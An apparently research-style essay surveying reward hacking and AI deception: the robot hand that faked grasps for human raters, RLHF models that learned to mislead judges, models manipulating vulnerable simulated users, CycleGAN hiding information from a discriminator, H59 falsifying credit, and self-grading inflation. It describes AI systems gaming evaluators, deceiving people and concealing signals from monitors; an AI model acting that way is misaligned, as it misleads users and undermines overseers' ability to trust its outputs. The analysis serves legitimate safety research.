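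Suppose a description contains 50 places where either of two words would work equally well. Those choices can carry 50 bits, enough to distinguish about a million billion messages, without a reader noticing anything odd. A map can hide far more, and 50 bits are too few to specify thousands of numbers exactly, but they could still improve the reconstruction if training rewarded it.

The study tested the descriptions on language models with a secret word, such as "snow" or "ship". For six of these models, the describing system revealed the word more reliably when it received activations from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it had trained on. A new version that received activations from 28 layers became better at picking up information from early layers, though the second model still rebuilt only layer 24. These tests measure whether a description mentions something the researchers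 already know is there, not whether its wording carries anything else.

To run the equivalent of Bashkirova and colleagues' palette test, researchers could paraphrase the description, keeping its meaning but changing its wording, and measure how much the reconstruction's accuracy dropped. A large drop would suggest that the reconstruction depended on the wording as well as the meaning. It would not prove that there was a code, because the second model might reconstruct less accurately from any unfamiliar phrasing. Researchers could check this by also paraphrasing descriptions written by people, which should contain no code, and comparing the two drops.

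## Experiments in which people were the evaluators

In a case that OpenAI reported in 2017, people who watched short video clips provided the score, and a simulated robot hand learned to look as though it was grasping an object. CycleGAN's score during training came from other networks and a formula, and H59's came from Eurisko's own records.

### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) introduced a training method for tasks that people can recognise but find hard to write down as a formula, such as a backflip. The full description is in a paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The method repeats four steps:

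1. An agent, the program that controls the robot, tries things out, and the system picks pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people preferred.
4. The agent trains to raise the reward model's score, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

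The reward model turns scores into predicted choices:

chance that a person prefers A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores two points more than B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent practised for about 70 hours. The reward model therefore supplied nearly all of the scoring, based on a small sample of human judgements.

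Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. That lowers the better clip's chance of being chosen from 88% to 84%, so enough comparisons will still show the right order. But more comparisons don't help if people keep making the same mistake.

The robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it instead moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. Evaluators couldn't tell the difference because the video gave them too little sense of depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

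*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators see only part of a scene. Training then favours behaviour with the highest apparent value, which is the value an evaluator would expect given what they saw. In the invented example below, a real grasp is worth 10 and a miss is worth 0. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and the evaluator can see whether it did. Hovering in front of the object never succeeds, but the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that it is a grasp. With the white lines, the evaluator's estimate falls to 10%.

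| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value, plain video | Apparent value, white lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hovers in front of the object | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Training rewards hovering when the evaluator sees the plain video, even though they are judging as well as they can, and rewards grasping when the video includes the lines. Lang and colleagues call the gap between apparent and true value the overestimation error, which is 8 for hovering in the plain video. They prove, for a simplified model of human choice, that training on apparent value can go wrong in two ways. Compared with the best possible behaviour, the trained system either increases this error or wastes effort on making a good impression, or does both.

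OpenAI's account of the hand consists of a few sentences and an animation. It does not give the number of evaluators or comparisons, how often people chose the false grasp, or how well the hand grasped after the fix. The experiments in Christiano and colleagues' paper cover standard robotics tasks, Atari games and a few new behaviours such as the backflip, but not grasping. Like H59, the hand is known from a short report by its developers, but the evidence is somewhat better because the animation shows the behaviour and the published method explains how training could have produced it.

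### When people's feedback worked

The same method usually worked well with human evaluators. Christiano and colleagues tested it on tasks that had a true score, which they hid from the agent. They compared people with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robotics tasks, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. Human feedback did better than the program's on one task, where the researchers told people to prefer a robot standing upright. On the game Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

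Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When all the comparisons came from the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and its rallies went on indefinitely. This happened because the reward model had learned only part of what the task required. A person shown the rallies could have corrected the reward model, whereas more comparisons would not have corrected the robot hand because the people making them could not see the problem.

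They also removed the robotics tasks' penalties for using too much force, because evaluators saw only video clips and could not judge force from them.

### Approval and correctness in language models

Developers have since used the same approach, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF made a model's answers more accurate or only more convincing. They chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a standard set, 34 on average.

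Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues trained the models with separate rewards, not these judges' evaluations. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one based on earlier human evaluations of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the set, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

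| Training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

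The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they had not become careless. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task and reward, made more errors on output produced after training, which means a few gullible people were not responsible for the increase.

The judges' comments suggest why they made more mistakes. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on the tests they wrote. One program passed all four of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

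Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the effect.

### A dispute about the training

In their 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, but the code cut them off after 482 before giving them to the model. Chandna and colleagues used another language model to check the shortened passages, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as not containing enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models never received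 the passages, so they had no way to recognise the right answer, but training could still reward an argument for sounding good.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. In the original set-up, they too found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, and their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave both it and the reward model the full passage, and asked Llama to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the passage cut as in the original set-up, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

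The researchers did not repeat the tests with human judges, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted more or fewer of the corrected model's mistakes. They also did not retrain the models for the task-specific reward or for programming. The code for the programming experiments had a milder version of the same fault, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the reward model's information deliberately, because real evaluators also lack time and information. That is true of their own judges, who would have had to read at about five times the normal speed to finish 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But the 2024 paper described its training as standard and did not mention the cuts, so readers could not have known how little information the model and its evaluator had.

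The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but it does not invalidate the measurements of the judges. The judges had the passage, yet they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Arguments that had scored well with a network unable to check them also convinced people who had the means to do so, at least when those people were short of time.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They distinguish paid annotators from ordinary users, and say the problem has already occurred in products trained on users' feedback. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and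 manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A check on a small random sample of users could easily miss this.

There is also evidence that real people have rewarded the wrong thing. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of training data in which evaluators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Neither example gives an error rate that can be compared with Wen and colleagues' figures.

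### Giving evaluators better information

Some advice can only be judged once its consequences are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see every product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. One assistant learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation had revealed whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A language model played the customer and gave the ratings in both cases.

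Liang and colleagues then tested the two assistants on 200 people. Each person rated the assistant out of 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. In the "true value" column, buying an unsuitable product counts as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1.

| Assistant learned from | First rating | Second rating | True value | Regretted decision |
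|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they would have given a developer no reason to prefer the better assistant. The negative value means that customers of the assistant trained on immediate ratings would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. In one example, an assistant trained this way falsely told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two televisions had it.

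The test with people compared two trained assistants but no untrained one, so it does not show how much training changed either. In the simulations, however, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered true value.

The simulated outcome helped because, much like the white lines in the robot video, it gave the evaluator information that the system being trained could not distort. The assistant's description of a television did not affect whether it had the right resolution. This works only if someone can simulate the consequences reasonably well, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated decisions would need other forms of simulation.

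Training can also make answers easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a model learned to write solutions that a second network could verify. As training progressed, human contractors working under time limits became faster and more accurate at evaluating its solutions. By the end, the solutions were as easy to evaluate as at the start, and considerably more of them were correct. So the rise in judges' errors that Wen and colleagues measured is not inevitable when a model is trained to convince an evaluator, and depends partly on whether the evaluator can check the work.

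### How often people miss errors anyway

People also miss many errors when no system has been trained to win their approval. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents assess teaching videos. To test human oversight, its developers planted errors in the system's assessments and asked experts to review the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

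The experts did not always act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, compared with 17% after seeing a correct assessment. A training process based on those ratings would use only part of what the experts had noticed.

Wen and colleagues' judges accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs even before the models went through reinforcement learning, so a high error rate alone is weak evidence that training had an effect. The evidence comes from the increase in that rate, which requires measurements before and after training.

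### Whether the judges' mistakes reached the training

A system can learn to exploit human error only if that error affects its score. The effect can be direct, when people judge the system's output as it trains, or indirect, when a substitute that shares their weaknesses judges it instead. The main cases differ in whether the effect was direct or indirect and in what researchers measured.

| Case | What supplied the training score | What researchers measured about people |
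|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | A reward model based on people's choices | No published figures |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models based on earlier human judgements, or two simple tests | Errors before and after training |
| Liang and colleagues | A language model acting as the customer | Ratings before and after the outcome, and regret |
| CycleGAN | Discriminators and the cycle loss | How often its maps passed as real |
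| H59 | Eurisko's records of credit | Nothing |

People sometimes mistook CycleGAN's maps for real ones, but only in tests run after training, so CycleGAN could not have learned from their errors. Those tests also did not measure whether anyone could detect the hidden signal.

People's mistakes evidently shaped the robot hand's training, but nobody published their error rate. Wen and colleagues measured people's errors carefully, but used a substitute for human evaluators to supply the training score. For programming, at least, the substitute's verdicts were fairly close to people's. They had a correlation of 0.59 with those of human judges, compared with 0.63 between two human judges. Because the substitute used tests like the ones people write, a model could learn to pass such tests without anyone evaluating it during training.

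Christiano and colleagues' robotics and Atari experiments came closest to covering everything, because real people's choices trained the agents and a hidden true score measured how well the agents had done. The paper reports the agents' performance but not how often evaluators chose the worse clip, or whether those mistakes became more common as the agents improved.

A more complete experiment would use one group of people to train a model and another to judge its answers, without telling the second group which answers the model gave before training and which it gave after. The task would need known answers, and both the model and its evaluators would need enough information to find them. A second model trained directly on correctness would show how much of any increase in errors came from the human feedback. The amount of human work required is a serious obstacle, since Wen and colleagues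 needed 150 hours of it even though none of their judges took part in training. Their models were also small, with about 7 billion adjustable parameters each, so the experiment would be worth running on much larger current models, which may make fewer but more convincing mistakes.

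## Whether the two cases belong with fooling human judges

The robot hand scored well because it fooled people. Whether H59 and CycleGAN did the same kind of thing depends on what counts as deception, and researchers have no agreed definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition. Existing definitions differ mainly on whether a deceiver must have intent and whether a program can be deceived.

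### Deception without intent

Biologists who study animal signals wanted a definition that did not depend on what an animal thinks. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, call a signal deceptive when three things hold:

1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
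3. X is not true.

An alarm call means "predator" because animals usually give it when there is one. When an animal gives the call with no predator near and its neighbours flee, the call is deceptive if the caller benefits from their flight and an error if it does not. An animal benefits when the share of its genes in later generations increases. The nearest equivalent for a program under selection or training is a higher score.

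H59 fits this definition well. The signal was its name on a conjecture, which usually meant that the named rule had helped to find the conjecture. The receiver was bookkeeping code, which responded by raising H59's Worth. This benefited H59, but it would have been the right response only if H59 had really helped. Bookkeeping code can count as a receiver because the definition depends on how a receiver responds, not on whether it can think.

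The benefit condition also separates H59 from the accident in Eurisko's log of March 1981, in which the variant H1-2 proposed a task and credited it to H1. That entry was also false, but H1-2 gained nothing from it, so Searcy and Nowicki would class it as an error.

The robot hand also fits. A hand that covers an object on screen has usually grasped it, and the evaluators responded as though this one had, which raised its score. Searcy and Nowicki (2019) add in a later chapter, *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, that unreliable signals may exist where they exploit a sensory bias in the receiver. The hand similarly exploited people's difficulty in judging depth from a flat video.

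CycleGAN is harder to classify because its maps had several receivers. For the second generator, G, the hidden signal was reliable because it varied consistently with the photograph, and G did better by using it. The map discriminator, however, gave generated maps the high values that would have been right for real ones, and the first generator, F, benefited. By this definition F deceived the discriminator. But adversarial training rewards every generator for passing off its output as real, so any generator that succeeds meets the definition, whether or not its output contains a hidden message.

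People also looked at the maps, and saw plain grey roofs where the photographs had dots. Nothing they did in response raised F's score, so the benefit condition fails. The blank roofs did not break a convention either, since real maps leave out such details. Searcy and Nowicki make a similar point about an animal that calls when it finds a lot of food but stays silent when it finds a little. Its neighbours would like to know about the smaller find, but its silence is consistent with what its calls normally mean.

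### Beliefs and intentions

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, the deceiver does not need beliefs or goals of its own. The paper includes the robot hand under the heading "Deceiving the human reviewer" and notes that the deception emerged without the system being explicitly aware of its evaluator.

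H59 and CycleGAN seem to fall outside this definition, because neither needed anyone to believe anything false to score well. But Park and colleagues also include among their examples of deception an evolutionary simulation in which an automated safety test was supposed to remove programs that copied themselves too quickly. The programs evolved to "play dead" during the test, hiding how fast they replicated. If an automated test can be deceived, it is hard to see why Eurisko's credit records cannot be. Park and colleagues could reply that the test's designers ended up with a false belief about the programs, but Lenat and his colleagues also had a false impression of H59 until they looked into it.

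A stricter definition comes from Francis Rhys Ward, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and three colleagues. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it as follows: an agent S deceives an agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it. Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. T believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. S intends an outcome if it would be willing to behave differently were that outcome guaranteed.

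The example is a war game. The signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak 10%, but the target can only see whether it defends or retreats. The target wants to attack weak signallers and leave strong ones alone. A signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for making the move that suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. The target's best policy is to attack anyone who retreats.

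| Weak signaller's move | Points if the target attacks whoever retreats | Points if the target never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |
| Defend | 2 | 2 |

A weak signaller therefore defends, and the target leaves it alone. The signaller would retreat if the target weren't going to attack either way, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The definition means nothing more than this by intention. The target keeps trusting the signal because it is right 90% of the time.

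The robot hand probably meets this definition. The evaluators acted as though they had seen a grasp. If their approval had been guaranteed, training would not have favored hovering over any other movement.

CycleGAN's F plausibly meets the definition with respect to the discriminator. If the discriminator had accepted every map as real, F could have drawn the dots visibly. A discriminator that detected the hidden code would presumably have classified the map as generated, since real maps contain no such code. F does not meet the definition with respect to people, because their reactions played no part in its training.

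H59 fails at an earlier stage, because the definition applies only to agents, meaning systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects. H59 was a fixed rule that would have kept adding its own name even if names had stopped affecting Worth. Eurisko as a whole might have adapted by no longer favouring the rule, but then Eurisko would be both the deceiver and the deceived.

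### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

More recent definitions have not settled the matter. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, build on the work on animal signals and explicitly allow the receiver to be an evaluation system. H59 could count as deceptive under their definition. They go further and say that some reward hacking works as signalling. Their example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI player ignored the race. Dharna and colleagues describe the boat circling a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scoring on average 20% more than human players.

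This is hard to call deception, because the boat did hit the targets and the game counted them correctly. If the boat was deceptive, so is almost any specification gaming, and the word loses its specific meaning. The example also fits poorly with the survey's own definition, which requires the receiver's belief to differ from the signaller's. The score counter made no error, although the people who chose the score were wrong about what it would reward.

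Other recent definitions are narrower. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) defines deception as an attempt by one agent to mislead another with untrue information, and a fixed rule like H59 does not obviously attempt anything. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates behavioural deception from strategic deception. Strategic deception requires a system to pursue an objective, represent misleading someone as a way to advance it, and choose its output on that basis. None of the three cases comes with evidence of such a representation, so they could be behavioural deception at most.

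Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why the outcome alone is poor evidence of deception. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it would trade and conceal the trade, although nothing in the program favours concealment because of its effect on the user. Shkolnikov therefore looks for a preference for falsehood that depends on what the program gains from it.

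Lenat's account of H59 fits that pattern, since the false entries he reports were all on highly rated conjectures, where they benefited H59. But he doesn't say whether H59 ever added its name to poor ones, and a fixed condition in its code could produce the same pattern without H59 weighing any advantage. A comparable test for CycleGAN would be to train versions with weaker and stronger map discriminators. If the hidden signal became fainter as the discriminator got better at detecting it, that would be direct evidence that training was hiding it from the discriminator. The noise and palette experiments tested only whether G relied on the signal.

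### Gaming a measure or tampering with it

The cases can also be sorted by what the system did to its evaluator. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates exploiting a badly chosen measure from interfering with the process that produces the reward. A system might interfere with the reward function itself, for example by replacing its manufacturer's update with one that always gives the maximum reward, or it might corrupt the information the function receives. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS show it at its destination, so it stops driving.

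Everitt and colleagues illustrate corrupted information with a grid game in which an agent earns points for bringing diamonds to a goal area. The reward function takes the image from the agent's camera as input. The agent can visit a certain square to stick a small picture of a diamond to the camera lens, where it stays as the agent moves. The reward function still counts what is in the image correctly, but it is now counting the picture instead of real diamonds. They treat this as a special kind of gaming in which false input produces the wrong reward.

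H59 resembles the car with the GPS bug, because it falsified the list of discoverers but did not change the formula for Worth. Everitt and colleagues point out that a system which uses the same information as its evaluator has some reason to keep that information accurate. That incentive offered little protection in Eurisko, because H59 could rely on the conjectures' ratings while falsifying the names beside them.

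Everitt and colleagues define this kind of tampering by how the input relates to the features that matter for the task. Putting a picture in front of a working camera therefore counts as tampering, although the camera records the picture accurately. The robot hand altered no file and the video showed the scene accurately, but the hand similarly broke the usual connection between what the video showed and whether the hand was holding the object. The case is borderline because the definition allows for some normal variation, and any robot hand will sometimes block the view of what it is reaching for.

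CycleGAN's cycle loss compared the original photograph with a reconstruction that really was accurate, so its low value was correct. People were wrong about what that value implied about the map, which makes this gaming without tampering. One could object that G, which reconstructed the photograph, was part of the measuring instrument, and that training made it more sensitive to faint signals. But the designers had set up the training to change G, so F, which produced the map, did not need to interfere with anything it was supposed to leave alone.

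Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, draw a similar distinction. They use "wireheading" for manipulating the measurement process and treat it as a special type of reward hacking. They cite the robot hand as ordinary reward hacking, so different writers can classify the same case differently.

Their experiment is a modern case similar to H59. Language models completed a task and then graded their own work. In one condition, the grade became the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. When Llama 3.1 was rewarded with its own grades on a summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while quality stayed at about 0.05. When the reward came from outside and the model did not grade itself, reward and quality were both about 0.20.

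Self-grades for summaries exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so more than half of the inflation appeared without any incentive. On arithmetic and on classifying film reviews, where the right answer was clear, there was little or no inflation without the incentive. A false entry in a system's favour therefore does not show that pressure on the score produced it. The equivalent comparison for H59 would use a version of Eurisko in which names had no effect on Worth. A rule that added its name to other rules' discoveries might still appear, but the added name would not raise its Worth.

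### Five questions about the three cases

| Question | H59 | CycleGAN | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what was the evaluator? | Code that turned recorded credit into Worth | Discriminators and the cycle loss | A reward model based on people's choices |
| Was any record or signal false? | Yes, the list of discoverers | The map passed as real, but the hidden code was accurate | The video was accurate but gave a false impression |
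| Did the score depend on the falsehood? | Yes | The adversarial part did, the cycle loss did not | Yes |
| Did hiding something raise the score? | No sign of it | Probably, by hiding the code from the map discriminator | Yes, by hiding the missed grasp from people |
| Did a person's false belief affect selection? | Probably not | No | Yes |

The last answer for H59 is uncertain because the rule misled people for a while and Lenat sometimes rewarded heuristics by hand, so his false impression could have raised its Worth. This is unlikely, because the Worth was already very high, which is why he and his colleagues became excited. He also mentions rewarding heuristics by hand when discussing fleet design, while H59 appears in his discussion of learning about heuristics. At most, their interest may have kept the rule running while they monitored it.

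H59's name was in the records for anyone to read, so it did not conceal anything either. Concealment would have helped H59 only if the program had checked for false names.

CycleGAN benefited separately from carrying information to G and from keeping that information faint. An invented example shows how large each benefit might be. Suppose F's adversarial loss is the squared difference between 1 and the discriminator's value, and the discriminator gives 0.5 to a map that looks normal and 0.1 to one with visible marks on its roofs. In the earlier example of light and dark roofs, a map that carried no information led to an average error of 0.3, which becomes 3 when multiplied by CycleGAN's usual weight of 10.

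| F's map | Adversarial loss | Weighted cycle loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain roofs, no information | 0.25 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| Visible marks | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Faint code | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Carrying the information in a faint code, rather than not carrying it, saves 3 points. Making the code faint rather than visible saves 0.56 points, all from the discriminator. Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from passing information between the generators, and the rest from hiding the code from the discriminator.

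The real proportions are unknown because Chu and colleagues did not report the discriminator's values for F's maps. Dharna and colleagues write that the map fools the discriminator "at least initially", which leaves open whether the discriminator later learned to detect the code.

The designer could also be fooled, by taking a low cycle loss as proof of a good translation. That mistake had no effect on F during training. It could affect which network was kept afterwards if a developer trained several versions and chose the one with the lowest cycle loss. The developer would then be selecting networks because of a false belief, and the selection would favor versions that hid information well. Zhu and colleagues' published comparisons relied on other measures instead.

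### One category or several

All three systems were under pressure to raise a score that could increase without any progress toward the designer's goal. This pressure works the same way whether the score comes from a formula, a network or a person. Even the robot hand was not purely a case of fooling people, because a reward model supplied nearly all of its scores. If the reward model had made errors in scoring the videos that people did not make, training could have exploited those too. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment also connects the two kinds of case, since training against a network produced arguments that misled people.

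The three cases are worth studying together because each can help predict when a system will game its evaluator, however deception is defined.

The argument for separating them is based on who is harmed. H59 gained credit that belonged to other rules. In the microscopy experiments, CycleGAN's hidden signal led another network to learn from false labels. The robot hand led people to approve of a failure. The law has reason to treat people as a special case, and the European Union's AI Act does. As Starace and colleagues describe it, the Act prohibits marketing or deploying systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, and a false name in Eurisko's records would fall far short of that.

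The remedies also differ. Protecting the list of discoverers would have stopped H59 but not the robot hand, which altered no records. White lines in the video helped people judge depth, but they would not stop a rule that edits a list. Africa and Ting argue more generally that a badly chosen measure needs a better specification, while manipulation of the measuring process needs a design that keeps the system away from its own reward.

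Human inspection shows the difference most clearly. It exposed H59 and, with the help of a contrast routine, CycleGAN's texture, but it was the check that failed with the robot hand.

These differences do not depend simply on whether the evaluator was a person or a machine, however. H59 and CycleGAN both had mechanical evaluators, yet protecting records would not have removed CycleGAN's hidden signal, and adding noise to images has no equivalent for a list of names. H59 is closer in one important respect to the robot hand than to CycleGAN, because H59 and the hand both gave their evaluators misleading evidence about what they had done and scored well as a result. CycleGAN did rebuild the photograph, and the only evaluator it deceived was a discriminator, which every generator of this type learns to fool.

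CycleGAN is therefore the weakest example of deception among the three. H59 can reasonably be called functional deception, though it misled a piece of code. Only the robot hand deceived people in a way that affected its training. "Specification gaming" covers all three, but someone choosing a remedy also needs to know whether the evaluator received misleading evidence and whether it was a person.

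### How researchers and the press have classified them

The people who discovered the two machine cases did not call them deception. Lenat wrote of "bugs" and "finessing". Chu and colleagues wrote that CycleGAN learned to "hide" information and to "cheat", putting both words in quotation marks. Their technical account treats training as an adversarial attack in which the victim cooperates. They presented the work at a workshop called Machine Deception, at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, but a workshop's title covers many kinds of paper, so it is weak evidence of how anyone classified this one.

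Journalists went further. Johnson wrote in a 1984 article that H59 had learned to cheat. A 2018 headline on the technology news site TechCrunch described a clever AI that hid data from its creators to cheat at its task. The headline presents the creators, rather than the discriminator, as the ones being fooled.

Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of *Specification gaming*, also keeps a public list of examples under that name, and it includes all three cases. She is a co-author of the collection by Dharna and colleagues, which groups the robot hand and CycleGAN together as systems that game a training signal. The hand appears under "Exploiting Human Perception", where Dharna and colleagues write that optimisation can lead a model to deceptively shape what a person sees. CycleGAN is instead an example of "collusion".

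The collection's other example of collusion is PAIRED, a method in which one program designs challenges for two players and earns a reward for the gap between their scores. In a robotics version, the designer appeared to tell the two players apart. It applied stronger forces to the player it was supposed to challenge and made the task easier for the other. "Collusion" suits CycleGAN better than "deception" does, because F and G shared a loss and both gained from the code. But unlike PAIRED's designer, which was supposed to treat the players alike, CycleGAN's two generators were supposed to work together, and only their method was unintended.

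Surveys of deception have mostly left out H59 and CycleGAN. Park and colleagues' examples of deception in systems built for a specific task include the robot hand and several game-playing programs, but neither of these. H59 could qualify under Chen and colleagues' definition, and their category of "goal-environment deception" could include CycleGAN as well, because it covers both collusion and gaming an evaluation.

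*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, treats evaluation gaming, reward tampering and deception as separate forms of it. Its example of tampering is a program that replaces the function checking its answers with one that always passes. H59 comes close to this, but it falsified what the checker read instead of replacing the checker. *RH-Detect* reserves the term "deception" for a model that conceals its methods strategically, such as an agent playing the word game Wordle that reads the answer from a file and then invents plausible guesses. CycleGAN is similar in that G received details that the map was not supposed to contain, but the experiments on CycleGAN give no evidence of a strategy.

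### How old AI deception is

AI deception is older than modern language models under any of these definitions, but how much older it is and how good the evidence is depend on the definition. If falsifying a program's records counts, the history goes back at least to H59, which Lenat reported in 1983, and the evidence for that earliest case is six sentences by one person. If fooling a discriminator is enough, deception has been part of the design of adversarial networks since their introduction in 2014, and CycleGAN's hidden signal adds little to the history. If a person's false belief has to contribute to the score, the robot hand of 2017 is the earliest of the three to qualify.

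Poker is a clearer precedent than any of them. A bluff works because an opponent misjudges the player's cards, so a program that learns when to bluff has learned when misleading someone is profitable. Shkolnikov uses poker to argue that this kind of optimisation came before modern language models. For example, Park and colleagues describe a recorded game in which Pluribus, a program from 2019, played five professionals. It did not have the best cards but made a large bet that scared the others into folding.

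Poker programs and the robot hand are therefore early evidence that AI systems could benefit from deceiving people. H59 and CycleGAN are instead evidence that a system can give its makers a false impression even when its score doesn't depend on what they believe. Neither makes it more likely that a language model is being strategic when it gives a false answer. As Shkolnikov argues, showing that it is requires evidence about how the model came to prefer the falsehood.
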